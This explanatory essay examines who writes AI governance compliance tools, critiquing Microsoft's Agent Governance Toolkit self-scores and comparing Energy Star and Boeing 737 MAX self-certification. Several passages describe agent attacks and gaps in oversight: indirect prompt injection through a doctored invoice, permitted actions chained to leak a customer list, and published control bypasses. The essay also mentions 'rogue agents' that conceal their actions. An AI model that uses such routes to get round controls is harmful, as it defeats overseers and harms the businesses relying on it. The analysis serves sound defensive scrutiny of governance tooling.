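# Who should write the compliance tools that measure AI governance

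## How a compliance score is made and who takes part

AI governance is the set of rules, safeguards and checks that organisations and states use to try to keep AI systems under control. A growing part of it concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools and have some freedom in how they pursue a goal. Companies that sell agents, or products to control them, now also publish compliance tools: checklists, test suites and programs that turn evidence about an AI system into a score, a grade or a pass. For example, Microsoft publishes a governance toolkit for agents that includes its own score.

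Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to read its invoices, match them to orders and pay them, mostly unsupervised. The seller's page gives the agent a governance grade of 94 out of 100, and the wholesaler's purchasing manager wants to know how that grade was produced. It took three steps: choosing the requirements, writing the program that calculates the score, and running that program on a particular configuration of the agent. The manager can't tell from the grade whether the seller did all three.

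### From a requirement to a certificate

Take a single requirement: keep a record of the agent's actions.

A compliance score begins with a standard, a written set of requirements that people use to assess a product or an organisation. ISO/IEC 17000, the common vocabulary for this work maintained by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a requirement as a stated need or expectation, which may be detailed or general (ISO, 2020). "Keep a record of the agent's actions" is a very general requirement. It does not specify what counts as an action, how long the record must be kept or who may delete it.

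The seller responds with a control, which is one specific safeguard. Here it might be a gateway, software that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. The seller also adds a line to its mapping, the document that matches a product's features to a standard's requirements. The line pairs the requirement "record of actions" with the feature "gateway log". The mapping shows that the feature exists, but evidence is needed to show whether anyone has switched it on at the wholesaler's.

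Evidence could be a month of log entries, a screenshot of the settings or an engineer's word, and most of it comes from the party under examination. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that the system under audit usually generates the logs, and that the agent, its provider or its host could alter them. They therefore rank evidence by who could have tampered with it. The agent's own account of its actions ranks lowest, and logs the provider controls are only one step higher. Records that an outside witness has secured, so that later changes can be detected, rank above those. The best evidence comes from protected computing environments in which the provider could neither alter nor invent an entry undetected.

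Someone then runs the tool. It might calculate the share of actions that have a log entry, compare that share with a pass mark of 95%, and award five points out of 100. None of those numbers are in the requirement. Whoever wrote the tool chose the pass mark, the five points and the working definition of "action", and so decided much of what the requirement means in practice.

ISO distinguishes several steps between a score and a certificate. A tester determines a characteristic of the product by a set procedure. A reviewer considers whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, and someone decides, based on that review, whether the product meets the requirement. Someone can issue a statement that it does only after that decision, a step ISO calls attestation. A program that turns a log file into a grade in a few seconds includes no review unless someone adds a reviewer.

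### First, second and third parties

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO classifies these procedures by who carries them out.

In a first-party assessment, a provider assesses its own product or an organisation assesses itself. This is commonly called self-assessment or self-certification, and the EU AI Act allows it for many high-risk systems. ISO also counts as first party the product's investors and advertisers, and any outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control.

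In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product. The wholesaler that tries out the agent before buying it is a second party, and so is a consumer group. ISO also counts regulators as second parties when they enforce rules that protect consumers.

A person or body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product carries out a third-party assessment. ISO defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. The definition does not mention money, so an auditor whom the seller chose and paid is a third party as long as the seller cannot give the auditor orders. ISO uses a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the outcome, which can include freedom from conflicts of interest, but the definition of a third party does not include it.

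At the end of the process, a first party issues a declaration and a third party issues a certification. Accreditation is a third-party statement, issued by a higher body, that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial. ISO reserves the word for that purpose, so a seller that advertises an "accredited agent" is misusing it, either by mistake or to mislead buyers.

### Five roles

Five roles lie behind a grade, whether or not five different parties fill them:

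- the author of the standard, who writes the requirements;
- the author of the tool, who writes the checklist, test or scoring program;
- the assessor, who applies the tool to a particular product or organisation;
- the payer, who pays the assessor and often chooses it;
- the overseer, who checks the assessor, for instance through accreditation or professional discipline.

ISO's vocabulary allows one organisation to hold several of these roles at once. The owner of an assessment scheme, who maintains its rules, may also carry out assessments under it. An accreditation body may get its authority from a government, from market acceptance or from the scheme's owner. The last arrangement already exists for AI agents. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC, the startup that wrote the AIUC-1 certificate, also accredits the certificate's auditors.

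According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the party being assessed pays for most third-party audits of algorithms today. They put these audits on the third step of their four-step scale of auditor independence. Self-review and review by another team in the same reporting line rank lower. The top step is an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone other than the assessed party and has enforceable rights of access.

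The author of a compliance tool can distort a score as much as the assessor or the payer can, though worries about conflicts of interest tend to focus on the latter two. Suppose the invoice agent takes 1,000 actions in a test week. It takes 800 of them through the seller's gateway, which logs every one, and 200 through a direct connection to a database, which logs nothing. The seller wrote the scoring program and defined an action as a call through the gateway. The wholesaler hires an outside firm with no ties to the seller to run the program, and pays the bill itself. The firm is independent and nobody lies, but the program counts only 800 actions, all of them logged, so the score is 100%. If it counted everything the agent did, the score would be 80%, well short of the 95% pass mark.

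A good reviewer might catch this, since the reviewer's job is to judge whether the evidence was adequate. But the reviewer would have to read the program's definitions, which is hard if the seller keeps the code closed, and learn about the database connection from a source other than the program.

The numbers in that example are invented, but the same thing happens with real measuring software. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite figures that a provider of verification infrastructure gathered from its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. The content of 298 pages changed between two observations, but 294 of those pages kept exactly the same length in bytes, so a tool that compared only lengths would have missed nearly all the changes that comparing content caught. Another 74 addresses returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes because the instrument stopped reading at that point. An assessor could confirm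 that the digital fingerprint of such a page is genuine without learning that it covers only the beginning of the page.

### The frameworks behind the grades

Sellers can cite several public frameworks instead of inventing their own requirements. The four here differ in who wrote them and whether a certificate is available.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), drawing on three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The framework is voluntary, applies to all kinds of AI and organizes risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Zeltser notes that it offers no direct path to certification, so "NIST-certified" on an agent's sales page would be an error at best. According to arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, NIST publishes its own mapping between the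 framework and ISO's certifiable standard for AI management, so companies don't have to rely on a seller's version. A public author also has someone to answer to. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, which the agency is now revising.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten kinds of risk specific to AI agents, including attackers who hijack an agent's goal, misuse of legitimate tools, poisoned memory and "rogue agents" that conceal what they do. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, and credits hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute as well as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Oracle. The list has no pass mark, so somebody else,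 who may well be a vendor, must turn a risk such as "tool misuse" into a test. OWASP launched the list with an "adoption challenge" that offers organisations recognition and certification for putting it into practice, but the announcement did not name an assessor.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the certifiable standard. ISO wrote it with its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and it covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which an organisation runs its AI. ISO does not issue certificates, and its *Conformity assessment* page directs applicants to outside certification bodies. In July 2025 it added ISO/IEC 42006, a set of rules for those bodies, which accreditation bodies also use when they assess the certifiers (ISO, 2025). IEC (2025) classes certification to 42001 as a third-party activity in the sense of ISO/IEC 17000.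 This is the most orderly of the four arrangements because it has written rules for both the assessor and the organisation being assessed. A seller with a 42001 certificate has had an outsider examine how it manages AI, but certification does not require that outsider to have tested the invoice agent.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the rules for SOC 2, and only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may carry out the examination. It covers how well a service company protects its customers' data, under one or more of five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Zeltser notes that it does not cover risks particular to agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report contains an assertion by the company's management and the accountant's opinion. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, says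 in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 "is not a certification". One company's examination may cover a single heading and another's all five, so a badge would leave out the detail that makes the report valuable. Accountants call the exercise an attestation, by which they mean both the examination and the opinion, whereas ISO uses the word only for the final statement that the requirements are met.

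In SOC 2, too, independent assessors work with tools that somebody else made. Dozens of software vendors now sell programs that connect to a company's systems and collect the evidence in one place, which saves clients from submitting dozens of screenshots. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot give the opinion. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and send their customers to them. Accountants are subject to the AICPA's standards, peer review and state accountancy boards, but the vendors are not. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, complains that vendors try to dictate how accountants perform the work. Linton and the other critics in that article have a stake in this, since cheap, fast reports take business from firms like theirs, and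 the vendors answer that they have made SOC 2 more accessible. But Pawlicki supports the use of such software in general, and objects more narrowly to contract terms that limit an accountant's power to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes accusations that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, faced in March 2026. An anonymous accuser writing as "DeepDelver" alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and steered customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports that the accusers examined were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Delve denies the allegations. It says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports and are responsible for the final opinions, and that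 the alleged pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Templates would explain a lot of identical wording, but not the accusers' further allegation that conclusions were written before the testing. Delve is correct on paper that the author of a tool is not the assessor, and any vendor whose software selects what the auditor sees could make the same defence.

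## Microsoft's toolkit and the score it gives itself

Microsoft has published a governance score without an auditor, and says so at the top of the page. Delve, by contrast, could point to the auditors who signed its customers' reports. Microsoft wrote a toolkit for controlling AI agents, devised a way to score it against NIST's framework, did the scoring itself and put the result online with its evidence. It also wrote a program that grades the toolkit's users from A to F. Both sets of grading rules are public, so an outsider can go through them line by line, which the wholesaler could not do with its seller's score of 94.

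### What the toolkit does

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change the code for free. In *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit's creator, Microsoft engineer Imran Siddique, compares the design to an operating system, which controls what each program on a computer may access.

Suppose the wholesaler puts the toolkit around its invoice agent. When the agent calls the payment tool to pay a supplier, the toolkit's policy engine intercepts the call and checks it against the wholesaler's policies, a file of rules such as "pay only suppliers on the approved list". The engine blocks the payment if a rule forbids it, and the toolkit logs the attempt either way. The check is deterministic, meaning that the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer, and Microsoft says it takes less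 than a tenth of a millisecond.

The policy engine is one of seven packages. Others give each agent a cryptographic identity and a trust score between 0 and 1,000, limit what low-trust agents can do, shut an agent down in an emergency, and check the signatures on plug-ins. Agent Compliance, the package that matters most here, grades a deployment and maps the toolkit's features to the EU AI Act, HIPAA (the US law on health data), SOC 2 and OWASP's ten risks for agents. Microsoft keeps an index of such mappings, including one to joint guidance from two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA.

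### How a deployment gets an A

Microsoft's *Compliance Verification & Attestation*, a tutorial for the compliance package, sets out the method. In basic mode, the program has a list of ten risks and pairs each one with a component of the toolkit. For "insufficient logging", the component is a piece of code named AuditChain. The program tries to load the file that should contain AuditChain and looks for something of that name inside. If it finds it, it marks the control as present. It does this ten times and calculates

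coverage = (controls present ÷ controls checked) × 100, rounded down.

A coverage of 90% or more earns an A, 80% a B, 70% a C and 60% a D. Anything lower is an F.

The program checks nothing else. It doesn't read the wholesaler's policies, open its logs or contact the invoice agent, and it works even if there is no agent. Microsoft's recipe for automated builds installs the full toolkit on the build machine with one line and runs the check there with another, so the result will be an A unless the installation went wrong.

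The thresholds are lenient too. A deployment can lack one of the ten controls, even the log, and still get an A, although the same run would report the verification as incomplete and turn the deployment's badge yellow. Microsoft's sample script for deciding whether to release an agent stops only at D or F. At B or C it prints that a review is required but keeps running, and then prints that the agent is clear for deployment.

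Microsoft presents the ten risks as OWASP's, but the tutorial contains two different lists under the same numbers. For example, number four is "unauthorized escalation" in the list that the program checks and supply-chain weaknesses in the list at the end, which matches the one in Microsoft's launch post. The list at the end also includes unexpected code execution and cascading failures, where one agent's error spreads to others, but the list that the program checks includes neither. Microsoft's defences against those two risks are in the packages Agent Runtime and Agent SRE, and none of the ten components that the program looks for comes from either package. The wholesaler could leave both packages out and still score ten out of ten, which the tutorial describes as full coverage of the OWASP list.

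The mapping to laws rests on the same ten checks. The program uses three of them for the EU AI Act, four for HIPAA, five for SOC 2 and three for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to Microsoft's table, the GDPR checks cover consent to data processing, among other things. Yet in its NIST scorecard, Microsoft lists the lack of any consent management as a high-priority gap. The GDPR checks test whether three pieces of code are installed: one that intercepts actions, one that keeps a log and one that gives agents an identity. These are useful to a company with GDPR duties, but having them installed doesn't establish that anyone consented to data processing.

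Microsoft offers a stronger option, evidence mode, in which the running deployment produces a file that lists the policies it has loaded, whether they deny anything, which tools the agent can use, where the logs go and which software versions are running. A strict setting fails the deployment if this evidence is missing or weak. This is an improvement because it would catch a company that had installed the policy engine without giving it any rules. But the deployment produces the evidence about itself, so the file would rank near the bottom of Ghanem and Al-Bander's ranking of evidence. The file also records only settings, and an agent with correct settings can still make mistakes, such as paying the wrong invoice.

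Each run ends with what Microsoft calls an attestation, a record of the grade, the date and the controls, along with a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Editing the record breaks the match, so anyone who keeps the original hash somewhere safe can detect later tampering, but not whether the record was misleading from the start. In ISO's vocabulary, an attestation follows a review and a decision, but Microsoft's follows ten attempts to load a file. The program can also produce a badge for the project's web page, reading "governance 100%" in bright green. The badge is an image whose web address contains the text and the colour, so anyone can make one by typing the address, without installing the toolkit.

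### Features and results

Microsoft's grade records whether a safeguard exists. But the wholesaler wants to know how many payments the agent made that it shouldn't have, how many bad payments the safeguards stopped, and how many good payments they held up by mistake.

Suppose two wholesalers use the same agent and the same toolkit. One loads forty carefully written rules, while the other installs every component but forgets to load any rules. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that with no policies loaded, the policy engine allows every action, while the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits an outside security team, Periculo, with spotting this. In basic mode, both companies get an A because both have all ten components, even though the second has no protection.

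Even the careful wholesaler can get bad results when every feature works perfectly. The policy engine judges one action at a time. If the rules allow an agent to read the customer database and to send Slack messages, the agent can post the customer list to a public channel, and the toolkit will log two permitted actions. Microsoft says the toolkit also doesn't detect indirect prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document change what the agent tries to do. A doctored invoice could therefore make the agent pay an approved supplier ten times the amount owed. Unless a rule caps the amount, the engine would allow the payment because the supplier is on the list. The log would be a complete and accurate record of what the agent attempted and whether the engine allowed it, but it would not show whether the outcome was what the wholesaler wanted.

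Other vendors have this problem too. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes several approaches on the market, including one that ties an agent's process to a particular invoice number, and concludes that the awkward cases it examined remain unsolved.

A vendor still has a decent reason to measure features. Microsoft can't know which rules the wholesaler will write or which invoices will arrive, but it knows what is in its own code. A feature check is quick and easy to run, gives the same result every time, and catches mistakes such as an update that silently removes the logging package. Features are also necessary for results, at least within one product, because the toolkit can't write a log if the component that writes it is missing.

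An F is a bad sign because missing safeguards can't work, but an A is very weak evidence of good results. A well-run deployment, a deployment with no rules and a build machine with no agent on it can all get an A. To measure results, somebody would have to run the agent on cases with known right answers and count the errors. Buyers mostly see the As, because sellers have no reason to advertise an F.

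### Nineteen items from NIST

The second score is for the toolkit itself. It comes from Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026), which has the same title as the NIST document it measures the toolkit against. Microsoft prepared its version for submission to NIST, according to a closing note. It reports that, of 19 items, the toolkit fully addresses 12 (63%), partially addresses 7 (37%) and has no gaps.

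Microsoft uses three levels:

- *fully addressed*: production-ready code, with tests and documentation, meets the requirement;
- *partially addressed*: the core capabilities exist, with documented gaps or limitations;
- *gap*: no code or documentation addresses the item at all.

By these rules, one relevant page of documentation is enough to avoid a gap. GOVERN 3, for example, concerns the diversity and expertise of the workforce that manages AI risk. Microsoft's evidence is the contributing guide, code of conduct, community guide and security policy of the toolkit's own open-source project. These documents are about the people who write the toolkit, not the wholesaler's workforce. Microsoft sensibly notes that this duty falls on organisations and is usually outside the scope of a toolkit. The natural mark would be "not applicable", but the scale has no such level, so the item counts as partially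 addressed.

The top level has a similar weakness. For GOVERN 1, NIST asks whether an organisation's policies for AI risk are in place, transparent and effectively implemented. Microsoft's heading for the item keeps only "in place". As evidence, Microsoft lists more than ten policy engines in several programming languages, with the file for each, but the wholesaler with no rules loaded has all of those engines too.

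In a few places Microsoft comes close to measuring results. Under MEASURE 2, the item on evaluating AI systems, it cites a set of attack data and a benchmark of 30 scenarios based on OWASP's risks, but it does not report how many of the scenarios the toolkit handled correctly. Under MAP 3, which concerns the benefits and costs of an AI system, it gives the speed of the toolkit's own checks, such as 0.011 milliseconds for a single rule. Those figures show the time the toolkit adds, not the costs of the AI system. Microsoft marks MAP 3 as partial for a different reason, that it has no model of business value.

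### Checking the marks

MEASURE 3, which covers mechanisms for tracking risks over time, is the clearest case of a mark that breaks Microsoft's own rules. The toolkit builds a baseline of each agent's normal behaviour, for instance forty payments a day to known suppliers, and flags departures from it. But it keeps the baseline only in working memory and loses it when the session ends. An invoice agent that starts a new session every morning would begin each day with a blank baseline, and the toolkit could miss a slow drift over several weeks. Microsoft states this limitation directly under the item and lists it again in its table of gaps, as a medium priority. It still marks the item as fully addressed, although its rules define the middle level as a core capability with a documented limitation.

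The obvious correction is to take one off the 12 and get 11 out of 19, or 58%. That turns out to be wrong, because Microsoft's marks don't add up to 12. Counting them function by function gives this:

| Function | Fully addressed | Partially addressed |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 5 | 1 |
| MAP | 3 | 2 |
| MEASURE | 2 | 2 |
| MANAGE | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of the marks | 13 | 6 |
| Total as Microsoft prints it | 12 | 7 |

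Moving MEASURE 3 to the middle level turns 13 and 6 into 12 and 7, which match the printed totals. Perhaps somebody at Microsoft downgraded the item in the summary and forgot to change the item itself, or perhaps somebody miscounted. The error lowers Microsoft's score from the 68% its marks would give to the 63% it advertises. The document prints the total twice, in the executive summary and under the closing matrix, but nobody added up the nineteen marks before it was published. A reviewer with no stake in the toolkit might have missed the error too, though adding up the marks is about the first thing a reviewer would do.

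The comparison with NIST's text raises bigger problems. NIST divides its four functions into 19 categories, and those into 72 subcategories such as GOVERN 1.1. Microsoft says that it assessed all 19 subcategories, but it actually assessed the categories. Using broader items makes it easier to claim that there are no gaps, because it is easier to find some document that touches on each one. For example, NIST's category MEASURE 2 has 13 subcategories, and one of them covers evaluating fairness and bias. Microsoft says elsewhere in the scorecard that the toolkit has no bias detection and no fairness metrics. Fairness would very likely be a gap if Microsoft had assessed all 72 subcategories, but it is hidden within a partial mark when only the 19 categories are scored.

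Three of the headings under GOVERN are also wrong. NIST's GOVERN 4 covers a culture in which teams consider and communicate AI risk, GOVERN 5 covers engagement with people involved in or affected by the system, and GOVERN 6 covers risks from third-party software and data. Microsoft puts third parties under GOVERN 4, "risk management processes" under GOVERN 5 and alignment with "applicable requirements" under GOVERN 6, and gives itself full marks for all three.

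Microsoft's evidence for its own GOVERN 6 score is seven mapping documents that it wrote about the toolkit. Writing mappings therefore earns credit in the next mapping, even when the mappings are incomplete. By Microsoft's count, its EU AI Act mapping covers 9 of 11 articles and its SOC 2 mapping covers 4 of 5 criteria.

Re-marking the scorecard with NIST's headings and Microsoft's rules would give 10 of 19, or 53%. NIST's actual GOVERN 6 could keep its full mark, because the toolkit has a lot of code for third-party risk, including signed plug-ins and a scanner for malicious tools. Nothing in the scorecard is evidence of a culture of communicating risk or of engagement with affected people, except perhaps the project's community documents, which would earn a partial mark at best. MEASURE 3 would also get a partial mark. This re-marking is generous because it accepts Microsoft's view of what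 counts as evidence and leaves the other marks unchanged.

Smaller errors support the same conclusion. The scorecard twice cites Article 28 of the EU AI Act for the obligations of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Those obligations are in Article 26, while Article 28 covers the national authorities that designate and monitor outside assessors. The cross-reference table gives the OWASP risk "excessive agency" a different number in each of three rows. Microsoft dates the document 14 July 2026 and says it reflects the toolkit as of that day, but on 7 June the page was already online with that date on it.

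None of these would matter much to a developer checking whether the toolkit has a kill switch, but they would matter a good deal to a compliance officer who copied the table into a report for a regulator.

Microsoft also changes its scoring rule between self-assessments. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) scores the toolkit against ATF, a separate framework for agents, and counts partly met requirements as met. Its result for the part on identity is "5/5 requirements met (1 partial)", and its overall result is 25 out of 25, with 7 partial. Under the rule in the NIST scorecard, the overall result would be 18 out of 25, or 72%. Under the ATF rule, the NIST scorecard would be 19 out of 19. Microsoft discloses the partial marks both times, but a reader who compared the headline numbers would conclude that the toolkit does far better on ATF than on the NIST framework.

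### The case for Microsoft

It would be unfair to leave it there, because Microsoft has done several things that most of its critics would ask for.

Microsoft opens both self-assessments with a disclaimer that they are "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit", and tells organisations to carry out their own assessments with qualified auditors. It cites its evidence by file, and often by line number, so readers can check the code for features such as the kill switch. It lists eight gaps, with a proposed fix for each. Its list of limitations is longer and blunter than anything in the scorecard, and says the toolkit is not a "turnkey compliance solution". Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside review that advises companies to try the software but not yet to depend on it, calls this self-documentation unusually candid. All of this material is free, so a small firm that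 has never read NIST's framework can start from Microsoft's mapping and correct it, which is much less work than writing one.

Microsoft's openness also made the criticism possible, since comparing its public documents with each other or with NIST's text revealed nearly every error above. If the company had published only "63% aligned with NIST", outsiders could not have found that the marks add up to a different figure.

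I don't think this settles the matter in Microsoft's favour, mainly because of the badge. Microsoft built the feature that puts a green "governance 100%" on a project's front page without the scorecard's disclaimer, so people who see only the badge get no warning. Inspectable code is also a limited safeguard, because inspecting it takes skill and time. Rubinlake notes that even changing a policy means editing a file, running tests and deploying, so compliance and legal staff depend on engineers. Those engineers would also have to check more than whether the code exists. According to the same review, an independent team that attacked the toolkit called its architecture sound on paper but published 15 ways to get around it. Under the scorecard's rules, a bypass lowers a mark only if Microsoft records it as a limitation.

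Microsoft also has a commercial stake, even though it gives the toolkit away. On the company's developer blog, Siddique (2026) presents the toolkit and Microsoft Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents, as a complete stack for agents in production. Microsoft (2026) says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for managing them. Customers who think their agents are well governed will presumably deploy more of them. But the core of the toolkit doesn't need any Microsoft cloud service and works with competitors' agent frameworks, so the company's interest in any single grade is fairly remote, and much less direct than that of a seller that makes its money from certificates.

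Microsoft seems to have seen the difficulty from the start. Siddique wrote in the launch post that agent governance is too important for any single vendor to control, and that the company hoped to move the project to a foundation where a wider community could run it. The move had not happened by the time of Rubinlake's review, which was online by early September 2026, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced one since. At the time of the review, the software was still a public preview and one maintainer had made most of the contributions.

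A foundation could take over writing the grading program, which is the role that matters most here. Outsiders can already propose that the program check OWASP's actual list, or that no deployment without a policy get an A, and the licence lets them make their own version with stricter rules. But they can't decide what counts as an A in the official version. Moving the project to a foundation would give them that power only if people from outside Microsoft joined the maintainers. The existing maintainers already had 265 open issues to deal with, by Rubinlake's count.

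## Product self-certification: Energy Star and the Boeing 737 MAX

Microsoft wrote its scoring program and then ran it on its own product. Manufacturers of physical goods have certified their own products for decades, but usually under rules that somebody else wrote. Two American cases show how even that arrangement can fail. A government agency set the requirements in each case, but manufacturers reported their own test results for the Energy Star label, and the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf.

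### Energy Star and the gas-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for products that use less energy than comparable ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 and later shared the work with the Department of Energy. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. The label was valuable to manufacturers because federal agencies generally had to buy labelled or similarly designated products, and buyers of some labelled goods got tax credits or rebates.

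A manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, entered its product's energy figures in a form or an online tool, and certified that the product met the specification. For most kinds of product, nobody checked the figures. A person reviewed an online application only if the software flagged a number as an outlier.

*Energy Star Program* (2010) reports a covert test of this system by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO staff created four fake companies that had only websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logos before any of their products had been approved. The staff then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation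 ended.

One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. Its energy figures were plausible, and EPA officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. Another was an air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Energy Star approved the air cleaner in 11 days and a computer monitor in 30 minutes. When a dehumidifier was listed as 20% more efficient than the best comparable model on its list, Energy Star emailed the company to ask whether the figure was correct, and approved the product after the company said it was.

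Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Sorting GAO's results by that requirement gives this:

| | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification required | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's word enough | 14 | 0 | 2 |

The two rejected products were a ventilating fan and a light bulb. GAO's fake company had written that the Home Ventilating Institute, the designated tester, had tested the fan. Officials checked with the institute, which had never heard of it. The one that got through was the air cleaner, which needed a file number from Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company, to show that it met a safety limit for ozone. GAO left the box blank, and when officials asked about it, they accepted an emailed reply that the product met the standard. So requiring an outside test stopped the fake products only when officials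 checked with the tester. Four products are a tiny sample, and GAO did not set out to test every safeguard, but it's easy to see why asking the applicant doesn't work.

GAO's test didn't measure how many real labels were wrong. Real manufacturers have reputations to protect and can be traced, and the agencies told GAO that they also relied on tests of products already on sale and on companies to report their rivals. GAO did not examine those safeguards, which caught some problems. After complaints from competitors, the Department of Energy reached an agreement with LG in 2008 about how to test certain refrigerators, and later ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. In January 2010 Haier settled a case over four freezer models that may have used more energy than it had reported, apparently because of a defective part. But the EPA admitted that the only products it tested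 once they were on sale were high-volume ones, and the inspectors general of both agencies had found no robust process for such tests. Only some of the forms warned that false statements are a crime, and the warning cited the wrong part of the US Code.

In December 2009, the EPA was already planning to have laboratories and trade organisations test products in most categories before Energy Star certified them. That plan predated GAO's embarrassing findings, although Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* presents the overhaul as a response to them. The EPA's inspector general had criticised self-certification as early as 2007. Since 2011, new products have needed certification by an outside body.

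It is hard to say how much this improved the label. GAO counted fake products that got through, so its test doesn't show how many real products had false numbers beforehand. If an independent test cost $5,000 (an invented price), testing all 40,000 models would cost $200 million, about 1% of the $19 billion that Energy Star reported saving consumers in 2008. That seems worth the money if it prevents even a few per cent of the savings from being imaginary. However, the $19 billion comes from a scheme that mostly did not verify its data, and manufacturers and their customers might not agree that the testing is worth it.

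Outside testers also can't fix a bad test, just as the wholesaler's outside firm couldn't fix the seller's scoring program. Before the change, *Consumer Reports* and the Department of Energy's inspector general had both found that manufacturers could use an appliance's computer controls to manipulate its measured energy use.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. US law lets the agency delegate part of that work to qualified private persons. Under a programme that dates from 2005, a manufacturer can run a unit of its own employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether its designs meet the FAA's rules. Boeing calls them authorised representatives, and it pays their salaries. An FAA office oversees them and does the certification work that the agency has not delegated.

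According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing by 2016. This included the plans for the flight controls and the stabilizer, the movable tail surface that keeps the nose level. Those plans covered new software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System).

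Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made it less stable in some conditions. MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. On 10 March 2019, much the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

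The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the extent of delegation, 87% in this case, does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It noted that most aviation authorities delegate work in this way because it gives them access to expertise they lack. The safety record supports the team's conclusion. Before the crashes, aviation had averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and the US had had one airline passenger death in more than ten years.

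The team criticized the FAA for not staying engaged. The agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The documents Boeing submitted never presented MCAS as one complete function, and Boeing did not update some of them when the design changed. The team also suspected that the FAA's oversight office had too few specialists, and found that some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft.

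### What Boeing knew and the FAA did not

The most detailed public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records. It assigns blame more harshly than the review team did, but its sequence of events comes largely from Boeing's own documents.

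In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond to such a condition within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the authorised representatives knew about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had not been required to share those documents.

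In June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval and the request. According to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation also found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the stronger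 version.

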